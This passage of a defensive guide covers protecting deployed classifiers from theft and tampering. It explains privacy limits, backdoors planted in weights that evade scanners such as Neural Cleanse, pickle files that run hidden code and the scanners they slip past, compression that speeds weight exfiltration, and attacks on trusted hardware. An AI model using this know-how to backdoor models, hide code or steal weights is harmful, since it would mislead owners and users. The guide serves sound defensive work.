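Sablayrolles and colleagues note that there is no consensus on a good value of ε and suggest that 0.01 would be enough. Few developers could train a useful network with ε that low. *How to DP-fy ML*, a 2023 guide written mainly by Google researchers, treats values up to 1 as strong protection and values up to 10 as reasonable. As the table shows, an ε of 8 guarantees very little. Actual attacks usually succeed far less than the limit allows, but an owner who relies on this is relying on experiments again.

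The usual method is DP-SGD. At each training step, the developer computes a separate gradient for each record, shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length, sums them, and adds random noise before updating the parameters. The resulting guarantee includes a second number, δ, which allows a very small chance that the limit fails.

The noise lowers accuracy. De and colleagues, in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022), reached 81.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8 and no other training data, while similar networks reach about 95 per cent with ordinary training. Starting from a model already trained on public pictures makes the drop considerably smaller. Jebreel and colleagues consider the drop unjustified, noting that even 1 per cent can have serious consequences in medicine. That view is reasonable for a large, well-trained model behind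 a service. The case for adding noise is stronger when the training set is small and sensitive and the file is likely to leak, as with a model shipped in an app.

The guarantee has two limits that an owner can easily miss. It usually protects one record, so for a patient with ten records, ε may rise to 10ε. It also covers only one training run. If the owner trains five versions on the same people with an ε of 1 each, the combined ε for a thief who collects all five is limited only to 5. The thief could then be up to 99.3 per cent confident that a candidate is a member when half of the candidates are.

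Liu and colleagues found that DP-SGD reduced membership inference, generally without much loss of accuracy in their tests, but was not effective against inversion or attribute inference. This is expected, because differential privacy is defined to hide the effect of one person's record. It preserves patterns shared by many people, such as what a typical member of a category looks like.

### When a stolen file is a personal-data breach

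Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal-data breach includes unauthorised access to personal data, so whether the theft of a model file qualifies depends on whether the file contains any. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, was more cautious that December, saying in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Jebreel and colleagues note that, under Recital 26 of the GDPR, that likelihood depends on cost, time and available technology.

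The opinion also asks authorities to consider who can access the model. An owner who judged a classifier anonymous because outsiders could see only its labels has to repeat the assessment for an attacker who has the file, preferably before a theft. The GDPR gives organisations 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a longer deadline and a higher threshold for notification, so an owner should check the rule in force.

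The UK Information Commissioner's Office points out in its guidance on AI and data protection that some models contain personal data by design. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new input by comparing it with stored training examples, and some support vector machines also keep training records. An attacker who copies such a file gets those records without having to infer them.

The table turns this guidance and the experiments into starting positions for a threat model. They are not legal rulings.

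| Classifier | What a thief could learn | Entry for a stolen file |
|---|---|---|
| Stores training records about people | The records | Personal-data breach |
| Face recogniser with one label per person | Recognisable faces | Personal-data breach, unless tests show that inversion fails |
| Trained on people who share a sensitive fact | Who has that fact | Possible breach, until tests with the file show that the risk is insignificant |
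| Trained on a large, varied set of personal records, with little overfitting | Uncertain guesses about membership | Possible breach, with the test results ready for the assessment |
| Trained on pictures of dogs or readings from machines | Nothing about a person | No personal-data breach, after a check for stray personal data |

For the middle rows, the owner should run the tests before deployment and again after each major retraining. The tester gets the file, the training settings and a pool of real candidates, and reports the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent or lower. The entry should also state what share of a plausible attacker's candidates would be in the training data. For an insurer checking its own customers against the HIV clinic's model, that share might be one in 1,000. A relative who already suspects the diagnosis might put the chance at one in two,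 and even a weak test could then be enough.

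## What an attacker can do by changing the file

An attacker with write access can replace or alter the model file that the service loads, which changes the answers that every user receives. This doesn't require computing gradients or skill with queries. For instance, lowering the small classifier's constant from −1 to −10 makes it answer "no" for every applicant whose three numbers lie between 0 and 1. A thief who only copies the file leaves the service unchanged and still has to prepare and submit each misleading input.

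The change takes effect only when the service next loads the file. Embrace The Red explains that an attacker targeting Husky AI would also have to restart the web server or wait for someone else to do so. The owner can use that restart to check the file.

### Three kinds of change

The crudest change is to make the classifier less accurate. Rehberger raised one constant in the last layer of Husky AI until a picture of a rabbit scored 86 per cent as a husky, and concluded that practically any picture would now pass. Users or routine testing would soon reveal sabotage on this scale. A loss of one or two points of accuracy is harder to recognise as sabotage, because it looks like the gradual decline that many classifiers show as their inputs change.

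A backdoor is harder to notice. The earlier one in the small classifier was a separate rule, but an attacker can also build one into the score:

s = 3a − 2b + c − 1 + 100 × max(0, c − 0.9)

If normal inputs never have c above 0.9, the new term is zero for all of them. An input with c = 1 gains 10 points and gets a "yes" for any a and b between 0 and 1. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* calls this kind of extra path from input to output an architectural backdoor. A reviewer can spot it by comparing the file's architecture with the original design, but this check won't catch an attacker who changes only existing weights.

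The third change is to hide a program in the file. Some formats store instructions as well as numbers, and the software that loads the file runs them. Rehberger altered the Husky AI file in this way too, and Embrace The Red reports that loading it displayed a message and sent the computer's name to another server. An attacker who does this can reach everything the service's account can, such as customers' uploads or other models, before anyone submits a query.

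### A purple dot on Husky AI

Rehberger wanted to add a backdoor that would make an existing model classify any picture with a large purple dot in the lower right corner as a husky. He retrained the model on a doctored picture, but his first attempt also taught it to associate white backgrounds with huskies, and a blank white image scored above 70 per cent. After he corrected this, the dot worked, but most of the test pictures also scored higher as huskies. On 1,316 test pictures, accuracy fell from the mid-80s to 71 per cent.

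An ordinary accuracy test would therefore have caught this backdoor. The standard error of an accuracy of 85 per cent on 1,316 pictures is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,316) ≈ 0.01,

or one percentage point, so chance can't explain a fall of about 14 points. Rehberger had assumed an attacker without the training or test pictures, who couldn't easily check the damage. An intruder in the training environment would have those pictures and could keep adjusting the backdoor until accuracy recovered.

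Once the side effects are gone, an accuracy test has little to find, because its pictures contain no triggers. If the altered model mislabels a share q of ordinary inputs, the chance that n test inputs include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

For q = 1 in a million and 1,316 pictures, that is about 0.13 per cent. With 100,000 pictures, it would be only about 10 per cent.

Comparing individual scores is a more sensitive test. Rehberger recommends running automated checks against the production service to see whether its predictions change. Since his retraining moved most of the scores, a stored list of a few dozen exact scores would have exposed the new file even if accuracy had not changed. The list would not expose the extra term in the small classifier, which leaves every ordinary score unchanged.

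### Searching a model for a backdoor

Backdoor scanners examine the model for signs of a trigger. Neural Cleanse, one of the best known, takes each label in turn and looks for the smallest change to other inputs that would make the model give them that label. A label that needs an unusually small change is suspicious. FeatureRE runs a similar search on the values inside the network, and UNICORN combines the two searches.

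*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) tested all three scanners on a backdoor written directly into the weights of trained image classifiers. It measured each scanner's advantage, which is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of clean models it flags. A perfect scanner scores 1 and guessing scores 0. The average over nine combinations of network and dataset was 0.12. A scanner that flagged 30 per cent of backdoored models and 18 per cent of clean ones would get the same score.

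An accuracy test could reveal the same backdoor in some networks. ResNet-18 lost between 7 and 9 points of accuracy on normal pictures on each of the three datasets, which an owner who knew the original accuracy would notice. But in a vision transformer (a recent type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10, the backdoor redirected 99.6 per cent of triggered pictures while accuracy on normal ones fell only from 97.5 to 97.3 per cent.

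In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by strengthening a direction that the network had already learned for telling two labels apart. Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoor in any of their 16 cases. They also tried each trigger on the unaltered model, which shows how much the change to the file contributed. The table gives four of the cases.

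| Model and pictures | Intended error | Trigger works on clean model | Trigger works on altered model | Accuracy, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, blood cells | Basophil → eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 99% → 99% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Automobile → truck | 91% | 95% | 95% → 94% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Ship → truck | 33% | 93% | 94% → 91% |
| ResNet-18, tissue samples | Background → debris | 53% | 85% | 93% → 84% |

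In the first row, the trigger was useless until the attacker changed the file. In the second row, an attacker with write access could do almost nothing more than someone who used a stolen copy to prepare an adversarial example.

An owner can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it, but the results are too uneven for this to replace using a clean file. Choudhary and colleagues trained their altered models further on 1 per cent of the original data. This cut the trigger's success rate from 60.8 to 21.9 per cent in one model, but the trigger still worked more than 99 per cent of the time in two others. Eggen and colleagues found that limiting extreme weights reduced the success rate from 88 to 35 per cent in one case, but it stayed above 70 per cent in most of the others.

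### Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked whether a better scanner could ever solve the problem. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor and later sells applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. This attacker controls the training, and so can do more than one who can only change the finished file.

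The first construction works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered model treats part of each input as a signature and changes its answer when the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The construction does not hide the verification step, so a person who reads the file may notice it.

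The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete file and the training data. The dishonest company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay random, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. One version relies on lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The backdoor's practical weakness is that its trigger is the same addition to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change, including an investigator, can find the trigger by subtraction.

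*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) identifies a larger weakness in the lattice version. The backdoor gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The paper's own construction does give its owner such power, and it works in deep networks. No test can detect it much better than guessing, however much computing power the tester has. But the network's first layer must be random and stay fixed, and the later layers must not exaggerate or flatten differences between inputs too much. The key produces pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical, whereas most backdoors let a small change to an input change its label.

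Choudhary and colleagues offer a proof for ordinary trained classifiers, again assuming that a particular statistical problem is hard. Their proof compares the backdoored model with the original after random noise has altered some of the original's weights. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce such noisy models. Their own claim of undetectability is a conjecture, limited to customers who have no clean model for comparison.

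These results all concern someone who must judge a file by itself. An owner facing an intruder usually has a clean model, and an owner who has kept the approved file's hash can tell that the file has changed without finding any backdoor. The results matter much more for a model that the owner bought or downloaded, or one whose training an intruder controlled. In those cases the backdoor was already in the file when the owner approved it, so checking the hash won't reveal it.

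Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only mislabel training data is in a weaker position. If training on labelled examples teaches the model to recognise a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training to recognise it too. In tests on four language models, the defender could reconstruct a trigger rule that was simple enough for the model to learn, and a rule designed to be unlearnable never worked for the attacker. The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which may be hard to get. The result does not cover an attacker who writes the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers.

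Goldwasser and colleagues suggest countering backdoors with a form of randomised smoothing, which doesn't require detecting them. It neutralises triggers much smaller than the added noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger.

### Files that run code when loaded

Hidden code is easier to prevent than a backdoor in the weights. Much of the danger from hidden code comes from pickle, a general-purpose Python format that can store instructions to call functions. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes malicious pickle-based models on Hugging Face that ran system commands on the computers that loaded them.

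Many scanners compare a file's function calls with a list of forbidden ones, so an attacker needs only one harmful function that the list omits. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 22 ways in which five common machine learning frameworks load pickle data, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. It also collected 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and the best scanner missed 89 per cent of them. *PickleBall* (2025), which proposes a safer way to load such files, tested a scanner that monitors the file as it runs. That scanner recognised one malicious file, but only after the forbidden call had run. *DITTO* (2026), a newer scanner, comes with seven harmful test files that bypass earlier scanners.

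A scan still stops careless attackers, but a clean result is weak evidence that a file is safe. The free tool ModelScan flagged Rehberger's altered Husky AI file, although it rated the problem only "medium".

Data-only formats prevent a model file from running code when it is loaded, unless the loading software has a flaw. Safetensors, the most widely used, stores arrays of numbers with their names and shapes, and the architecture comes from program code that the owner controls. The newer Keras format can contain code, but Keras does not run it by default. Embrace The Red warns that older Keras formats lack this protection. The service should therefore accept one safe format and reject all others, because an attacker could otherwise supply an older type of file.

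Converting a pickle file usually means loading it, which can run code hidden in the file, so an owner should convert untrusted files on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys. Conversion preserves every weight, so it also preserves any backdoor in the weights, such as one that makes the model label images with a purple dot as "husky".

### From the approved file to the running service

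The owner can protect an approved model in four steps:

1. **Hash the approved files.** After testing, the release team computes a hash of everything that determines the answers, including the list of labels and the threshold. Swapping the words "yes" and "no" in a label list would reverse every decision without touching a weight.
2. **Sign the hash.** Rehberger kept the expected hash in a separate file, so that an attacker had to change two things. This adds little if one account can write to both. With a signature, the release team keeps a private key away from the server, and the server holds only a public key that can verify signatures but can't create them.
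3. **Verify before loading.** The service reads the file into memory, checks that copy and loads the same copy. If it checked the file on disk and then read it again, an intruder could swap the file in between. The check must come first because hidden code runs during loading. If it fails, the service refuses the file and raises an alert.
4. **Log every change.** The audit log described earlier covers this step.

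Signing tools for models are recent. Google (2023) proposed applying two existing software security projects, Sigstore and SLSA, to machine learning. Sigstore signs files and makes the signatures public, and SLSA sets rules for recording how software was built. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, then developed a tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version on 4 April 2025. The tool handles models of any format and size, and lets the signer use Sigstore, a self-signed certificate or an ordinary key pair, with the same hashing method for all three. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, reports that NVIDIA is adopting the standard for its model catalogue.

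Signing is particularly useful when one team trains the model and another deploys it, since the second team can't recognise the right file by looking at it. A signed record can also state which data, code and training run produced the model. If the owner later discovers an intruder in a training system, they can use these records to identify every model that came from that system. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, approved guidance on such records in September 2025 (*Signing ML Artifacts*, 2025).

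### What a valid signature leaves open

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that verification confirms a model is exactly what its creators intended. The bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example could verify its supplier's signature and still approve fraudulent loans, because the supplier intended the backdoor.

An intruder who controls the signing process can also get a valid signature for an altered file. If a script signs whatever the training system produces, write access to the training system is enough. The release team should sign a file only if its hash matches that of the file they tested, and should use a signing account that the training system can't access. Afterwards, the owner can check public signature logs for signatures that nobody on the team remembers making.

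An attacker can also replace the current model with an older version. Suppose an intruder has stolen last year's classifier and prepared inputs that fool it. If the intruder puts that classifier back on the server, those inputs will fool the service, and the file's signature will still be genuine. The service must therefore check that the file is the version it expects, as well as that its signature is valid.

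Checking the model file when it loads does not detect later changes. A server may run for weeks between restarts, and an intruder with administrator rights could alter the weights in memory or switch off the check. Rehberger's regular prediction tests help because they are run on the live service, though they don't detect a backdoor that leaves the test scores unchanged. Restarting the service from a verified file removes a change in memory, but the intruder can repeat it if they still control the machine.

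### Proving who replaced a model

After an incident, the model's owner must be able to tell from the log who changed the model and which users received the altered answers. Rehberger's audit record in Embrace The Red includes the time, the account, the program and the file. The owner needs a few more entries to connect that record with a release.

| Entry | What an investigator learns from it |
|---|---|
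| Time of the change | Which backups are older than the change |
| Original login and session number | Who logged in, even if they later switched to an administrator account |
| Program used | Whether the normal release tool or someone working by hand replaced the file |
| Hash before and after | Exactly which model replaced which |
| Approval and signer | Whether anyone authorised the release |
| Hash and time at each loading | When users began and stopped receiving the altered model's answers |

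A record of the change may not prove who made it. Rehberger's sample record lists the account as "ubuntu", the default name on many Linux servers. If several engineers log in under that name, any of them can deny having made the change. The session number may help, because an investigator can match it with the login records to find the key or computer that opened the session.

A signature made with a personal key is harder to deny than a log entry, which an administrator may be able to forge. The engineer who holds the key can still claim that someone stole it, and in an assumed breach that may be true. Rehberger also suggests that the security team send engineers regular summaries of activity on important files. If a summary lists a model replacement under an engineer's name that the engineer didn't make, they can report the stolen account while the intruder is still using it.

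## Choosing controls that still work after the first breach, and testing them

An intruder can usually switch off any control that runs on a machine they have already taken over. Someone with administrator rights on the serving machine can edit the logs there, which is why Rehberger sends Husky AI's audit records to another machine. The owner should check whether each control still works when the intruder starts from each foothold in the threat model.

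### Eight controls and four footholds

Most reviews of a deployed classifier need to consider only four footholds: an engineer's account, the model registry, administrator rights on the serving machine, and the cloud administration account, which can create users, change permissions and copy disks. The table shows how well eight common controls work against an intruder who has each one.

| Control | Engineer's account | Model registry | Administrator on the serving machine | Cloud administration |
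|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies | Works for every deleted copy | Works for deleted versions | Fails, because the service needs its copy | Leaves less to find |
| Short-lived credentials | Work between approved sessions | Fail, because the intruder needs no login | Fail, for the same reason | Fail, because the intruder can issue new ones |
| Two-person control | Works if every download needs a second person | Fails if the registry enforces it | Fails, because the service has already loaded the file | Fails if the intruder can change the rule |
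| Encryption at rest | Fails if the account may decrypt | Works if the keys are elsewhere | Fails, because memory holds the decrypted model | Works only if the keys are outside the cloud account |
| Network separation | Works if laptops cannot reach the model store | Slows the next move | Slows the next move | Fails, because the intruder can redraw the network |
| Outbound limit | Fails if the account can download to a laptop | Depends on the file's size | Depends on the file's size | Fails unless the limit is physical |
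| Access alerts | Work for unusual reads | Work if the storage keeps its own log | Weak, because copying memory opens no file | Fail if the intruder controls the logs |
| Decoy files | Work if the intruder opens one | Work if the intruder copies everything | Weak, because the real model is already at hand | Weak, because the settings show which file is real |

Most of the controls fail in the last column, because one account can undo them all. The owner can limit cloud administration rights to very few people, and put the keys, the logs and the outbound limit under a separate account that the cloud administrator cannot change.

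RAND uses the term "independent security layers" for defences that hold even when all the others have failed. If two layers each fail in 10 per cent of attacks and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 per cent. But if one administrator account can switch off both layers, an intruder who controls that account can disable them both.

### Copies, credentials and approvals

Deleting a copy is the only control in the table that no intruder can reverse. RAND recommends keeping weights on servers and off laptops, and searching regularly for stray copies. For models that need stronger protection, it recommends storing weights in a few centrally managed locations and letting no more than 20 people make new copies, though a company with four engineers needs a much lower limit.

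IBM recommends treating people who work on training systems like database administrators, by giving them separate accounts that they use only for that work. It also recommends expiry dates on access tokens and automatic shutdown of idle cloud machines. An intruder can't use an expired token or a machine that is switched off.

Two-person control means that one person requests a sensitive action and another approves it. RAND warns that people can bypass the rule, for example by using a setting that forces a change through or by directly accessing files normally reached through a controlled tool. An intruder who holds two employees' devices can also both request and approve an action. For the best-protected models, RAND therefore suggests a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code that handles the weights, so that other staff have time to notice it.

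The two-person rule has an easily missed gap because the serving machine must be able to restart at night and load the model without waiting for two people to approve it. The service's own account can therefore read the file at any time, so it needs an entry in the threat model, just as each engineer's account does.

### Encryption and network separation

Encryption at rest makes a stored file unreadable without a key. In the content-moderation example, the contractor's account could read the backups. If the platform had encrypted them and withheld the key from that account, the intruder would have copied a file they couldn't read. The NSA guidance recommends keeping keys in a hardware security module, a device that performs decryption without releasing the key, and storing them separately from the encrypted archive so that one intrusion does not reach both.

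Encryption does not protect a model from anyone using an account with permission to decrypt it, including an attacker who has stolen an engineer's account.

Network separation limits which machines can communicate. A serving machine only needs to receive queries, return labels and fetch approved models, so the firewall can block everything else. The NSA guidance recommends allow lists, which permit only named connections, and a restricted zone for the weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also recommends that applications reach a model only through a narrow, hardened interface.

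A narrow interface can still leak the model. RAND's example is a function that returns one chosen weight, which a user could call repeatedly until they had every weight. The four queries to an ordinary prediction service revealed the small classifier in much the same way. For the most sensitive models, RAND would deny even authorised researchers direct read access and have them work through reviewed functions, over a limited outbound channel or in an isolated room.

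### Alerts and decoys

An access alert is useful only if someone can tell it apart from routine activity. Suppose 20 engineers each read the model file five times a week. An alert on every read would produce 100 false alarms a week, and the defenders would soon ignore them. Alerting only on unusual times, addresses or volumes reduces the false alarms, but an intruder who copies the file during office hours from an engineer's laptop may not trigger an alert.

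The NSA guidance also calls for a way to block a suspected user immediately, or to cut all inbound connections to the model in a major incident. Defenders should cut outbound connections too, because otherwise a program the intruder has already started may keep sending the file.

A decoy, or honeypot, is a false target that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. RAND suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee uses, setting an alert for when anyone opens it, and telling few employees that it exists. It adds that many of the experts it consulted consider honeypots ineffective. Their doubt seems reasonable for a classifier, since an intruder who reads the service's settings will go straight to the real file. Backup software and virus scanners may also open the decoy and cause false alarms. A decoy is easy enough to set up that it is worth adding to other alerts,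 but the owner shouldn't treat the lack of an alert from it as evidence that nobody has broken in.

### How long the file takes to leave

An outbound limit caps the amount of data that can leave a machine or network. The principle, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) puts it, is that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. The time needed to send a file is

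time = size of the file / outbound rate.

With a transfer limit of 1 MB per second, copying a 500 MB classifier takes about 8 minutes, and copying a 1 TB model takes about 11.6 days. The large model's owner therefore has more than a week to notice the transfer, while the classifier's owner would have to respond almost at once.

An intruder can shorten the transfer by compressing the file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, stored a language model with 1.5 billion parameters in about 1.15 bits per parameter. After further training, it scored only 1.6 per cent lower on a standard knowledge test. They describe this as 16-fold compression, although it is nearer 14-fold if the original used 16 bits per parameter. They compressed language models, so a classifier may shrink by a different amount.

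| Outbound rate | 500 MB classifier | 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 8.3 minutes | 11.6 days |
| 1 MB per second, after 16-fold compression | 31 seconds | 17.4 hours |
| 1 KB per second | 5.8 days | 32 years |
| 400 KB per hour | 52 days | 285 years |

Brown and colleagues also estimate the chance that a thief finishes undetected. If the defenders have a probability p of noticing the transfer on any given day, and it takes T days, that chance is

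(1 − p)^T.

With a 5 per cent chance of detection per day, a thief sending the full 1 TB would finish undetected 55 per cent of the time. After 16-fold compression, the figure would be 96 per cent.

The last row of the table comes from RAND's example of a server on which trusted researchers can run any code but can take out only 400 KB an hour. RAND gives this as about 100 bits per second, but it is about 111 bytes per second. In another version, each researcher may take out 1 GB a month. One researcher would then need about 83 years to remove a 1 TB model, but could remove the 500 MB classifier with half of one month's quota.

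Scaling the limit to the model's size instead can make it too strict for a small model. For its fourth security level, RAND suggests that outbound data should not exceed about 5 per cent of the weights' size in a year. For the classifier, that is 25 MB a year, or 68 KB a day. If each answer takes 100 bytes, the service could return only about 685 labels a day. The same rule would allow a 1 TB model 137 MB a day, enough for a great deal of text. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them very useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate users.

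A classifier has an advantage here because its answers are short. A service that returns ten 100-byte answers per second needs only 1 KB per second, a thousandth of the rate in the first row. At that rate, an attacker would need nearly six days to copy out the uncompressed file. The owner should therefore base the limit on the service's measured traffic rather than the speed of the network connection.

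*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests the further rule that a message may leave the serving machine only in reply to a request. This stops a program on the machine from initiating a transfer of the file to an outside address. An intruder could still make requests from ordinary accounts and hide pieces of the file in the answers, but doing so would leave a long series of queries.

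The limit doesn't work if data can leave by another route, such as a backup connection, a removable drive or an engineer's download. A cloud administrator can also raise a limit set in software. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit around the weights, intended to hold even when other defences fail. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted disks, which staff would have to guard. They acknowledge that this design might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

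### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is hardware-isolated memory meant to keep data secret even from the machine's administrator. It addresses the weakest column but one in the table of controls, where the intruder controls the serving machine and the decrypted model is in memory. It works in four steps:

1. **Sealed memory.** The processor encrypts the memory that the protected program uses, so the operating system and other programs can read only scrambled data.
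2. **Attestation.** The processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The signed statement tells an outsider which program is running and that it is running on genuine protected hardware.
3. **Key release.** The owner's key service checks the statement. It sends the key for the model file only if the program is one the owner has approved.
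4. **Use.** The program decrypts the model inside the protected memory and returns only labels.

Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that current products from Intel, AMD and Nvidia aim to protect whole virtual machines or graphics processors, even from an attacker who fully controls the system's software. An intruder with administrator rights could still stop the service or send it queries, but could not simply copy the model from memory.

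RAND sets three conditions for protecting weights this way. The hardware must resist physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights must never leave the protected environment, and the environment must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's answers. The last condition matters because the hardware does not stop an approved program from leaking the weights. If the program has a debugging function that prints them, attestation will still confirm that the program is genuine, and the key service will release the key.

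The hardware also protects only what is inside the environment. If an unencrypted copy of the model remains in a notebook folder, an intruder can take that copy instead.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to the server and installs an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory, to observe the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000 and that the attack extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. They included attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy.

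Losing an attestation key is worse than losing the contents of one machine's memory. Anyone who holds the key can sign a false statement that a program is running on protected hardware. The owner's key service would accept the statement and send the model's key to an unprotected machine. The researchers also showed that an attacker could use a stolen attestation key to defeat Nvidia's protection for graphics processors and run AI workloads without that protection.

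WireTap and BatteringRAM, similar attacks on an older type of memory, had already appeared, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation, because it does not claim that its product resists physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial products generally exclude such attacks from their threat models. They add that Nvidia's Blackwell processors depend on the main processor's protected environment to isolate their memory, so a weakness in one can expose the other.

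For most owners, these attacks change one entry in the threat model. The hardware still protects against an intruder who broke in over the internet, because that intruder can't insert a device into the server, but it doesn't protect against a data-centre employee who can open the server unobserved. An owner who rents machines is therefore trusting the provider's physical security as well as its chips. A key service that accepts statements only from known machines would limit the damage from a key stolen elsewhere.

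### Protecting only part of a model

Phones and other small devices often have too little protected memory for a whole neural network. Some developers therefore disguise a few important weights, keep the means of restoring them in protected memory, and leave the other weights exposed on the graphics processor.

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes how an attacker can defeat NNSplitter, a scheme that disguises only 0.002 per cent of a model's weights. If the attacker sorts a layer's weights by size, the trained weights form a smooth curve and the disguised ones stand out as clusters. The attacker can then discard and retrain only the disguised weights, which takes far less work than building a new model.

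Disguising every weight isn't always enough either. Developers often start from a public model and adjust it, so the private weights remain similar to the public ones. An attacker can match the disguised weights to the public ones and reverse a simple disguise, such as multiplication by a hidden factor.

The method that Zheng and colleagues propose splits the weights into parts that are uninformative on their own. The small classifier shows the idea. Its weights can be written as

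(3, −2, 1) = (1, −4, −1) + 2 × (1, 1, 1).

The exposed processor receives the two lists on the right, and the protected environment keeps the multiplier 2 and the constant −1. For the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), the exposed processor computes −1.3 from the first list and 1.1 from the second. The protected environment then calculates −1.3 + 2 × 1.1 − 1 = −0.1, which is the correct score. The real method uses many shared patterns, adds decoys, shuffles the order and masks the inputs with random noise.

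Hiding the weights this way slows the model. In tests on small images, the method processed 71 per cent as many images per second as the baseline, compared with 56 per cent for an earlier scheme, GroupCover. At those rates, an owner would need about 1.4 times as many machines to handle the same load, or 1.8 times with GroupCover.

Zheng and colleagues measured security by dividing the accuracy of an attacker's copy by the accuracy of a copy built from queries alone. The ratio was 2.6 without protection, 1.95 to 2.44 with three older schemes, 1.14 with GroupCover and 0.56 with their own scheme. An attacker could do better than 0.56 by ignoring the disguised file and using queries alone, which would bring the ratio back to 1. The result therefore shows only that one attack failed, and a better one might do more.

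The paper is also unfinished, since its abstract has a placeholder where the overhead saving should be, and it assumes the protected environment is perfectly secure. An owner who ships a model in an app should still list the access level as "one copied file" and treat this kind of protection as a way to delay an attacker.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report groups controls into five security levels (SLs), each meant to stop one of five classes of attacker. Every level includes the controls of the levels below it.

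| Level | Attack it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Access controls, access logs and multifactor login |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Weights only on servers, managed keys and tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime groups and insiders | Few central copies, no direct reading of weights and two independent layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Physical outbound limits, trusted execution environments and four independent layers |
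| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network or purpose-built hardware, and eight independent layers |

SL3 requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of staff, whichever is larger, and SL4 requires about 100 people. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

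RAND offers the levels as a way to compare security measures with likely results, not as a standard. They concern the theft of very large models and leave out protection against alteration. The owner of an ordinary classifier can use SL2 as a checklist but should add the signing and version checks described earlier and a control against insiders, whom SL2 excludes.

Frontier developers have adopted parts of the scheme. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's levels when it recommends security for models with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic limits outbound traffic, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. The draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 is meant to let developers reach that level by 2028 or 2029. It credits senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for their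 contributions, with a note that being listed does not necessarily mean they endorse the contents.

Regulators have been less specific. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their practices for securing unreleased weights but lets them choose the security level. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most powerful models are expected to state which attackers their security should stop. Neither document was written for companies with smaller systems, such as spam filters.

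RAND's July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applies a similar five-level scheme to research ideas. Its central principle is compartmentalisation, or limiting how much any one person or system can reveal. A classifier's owner can apply this by storing the model file, the preprocessing code and the training settings under separate permissions, because a thief with all three can prepare better attacks than one with only the model file.

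### Running an assumed-breach exercise

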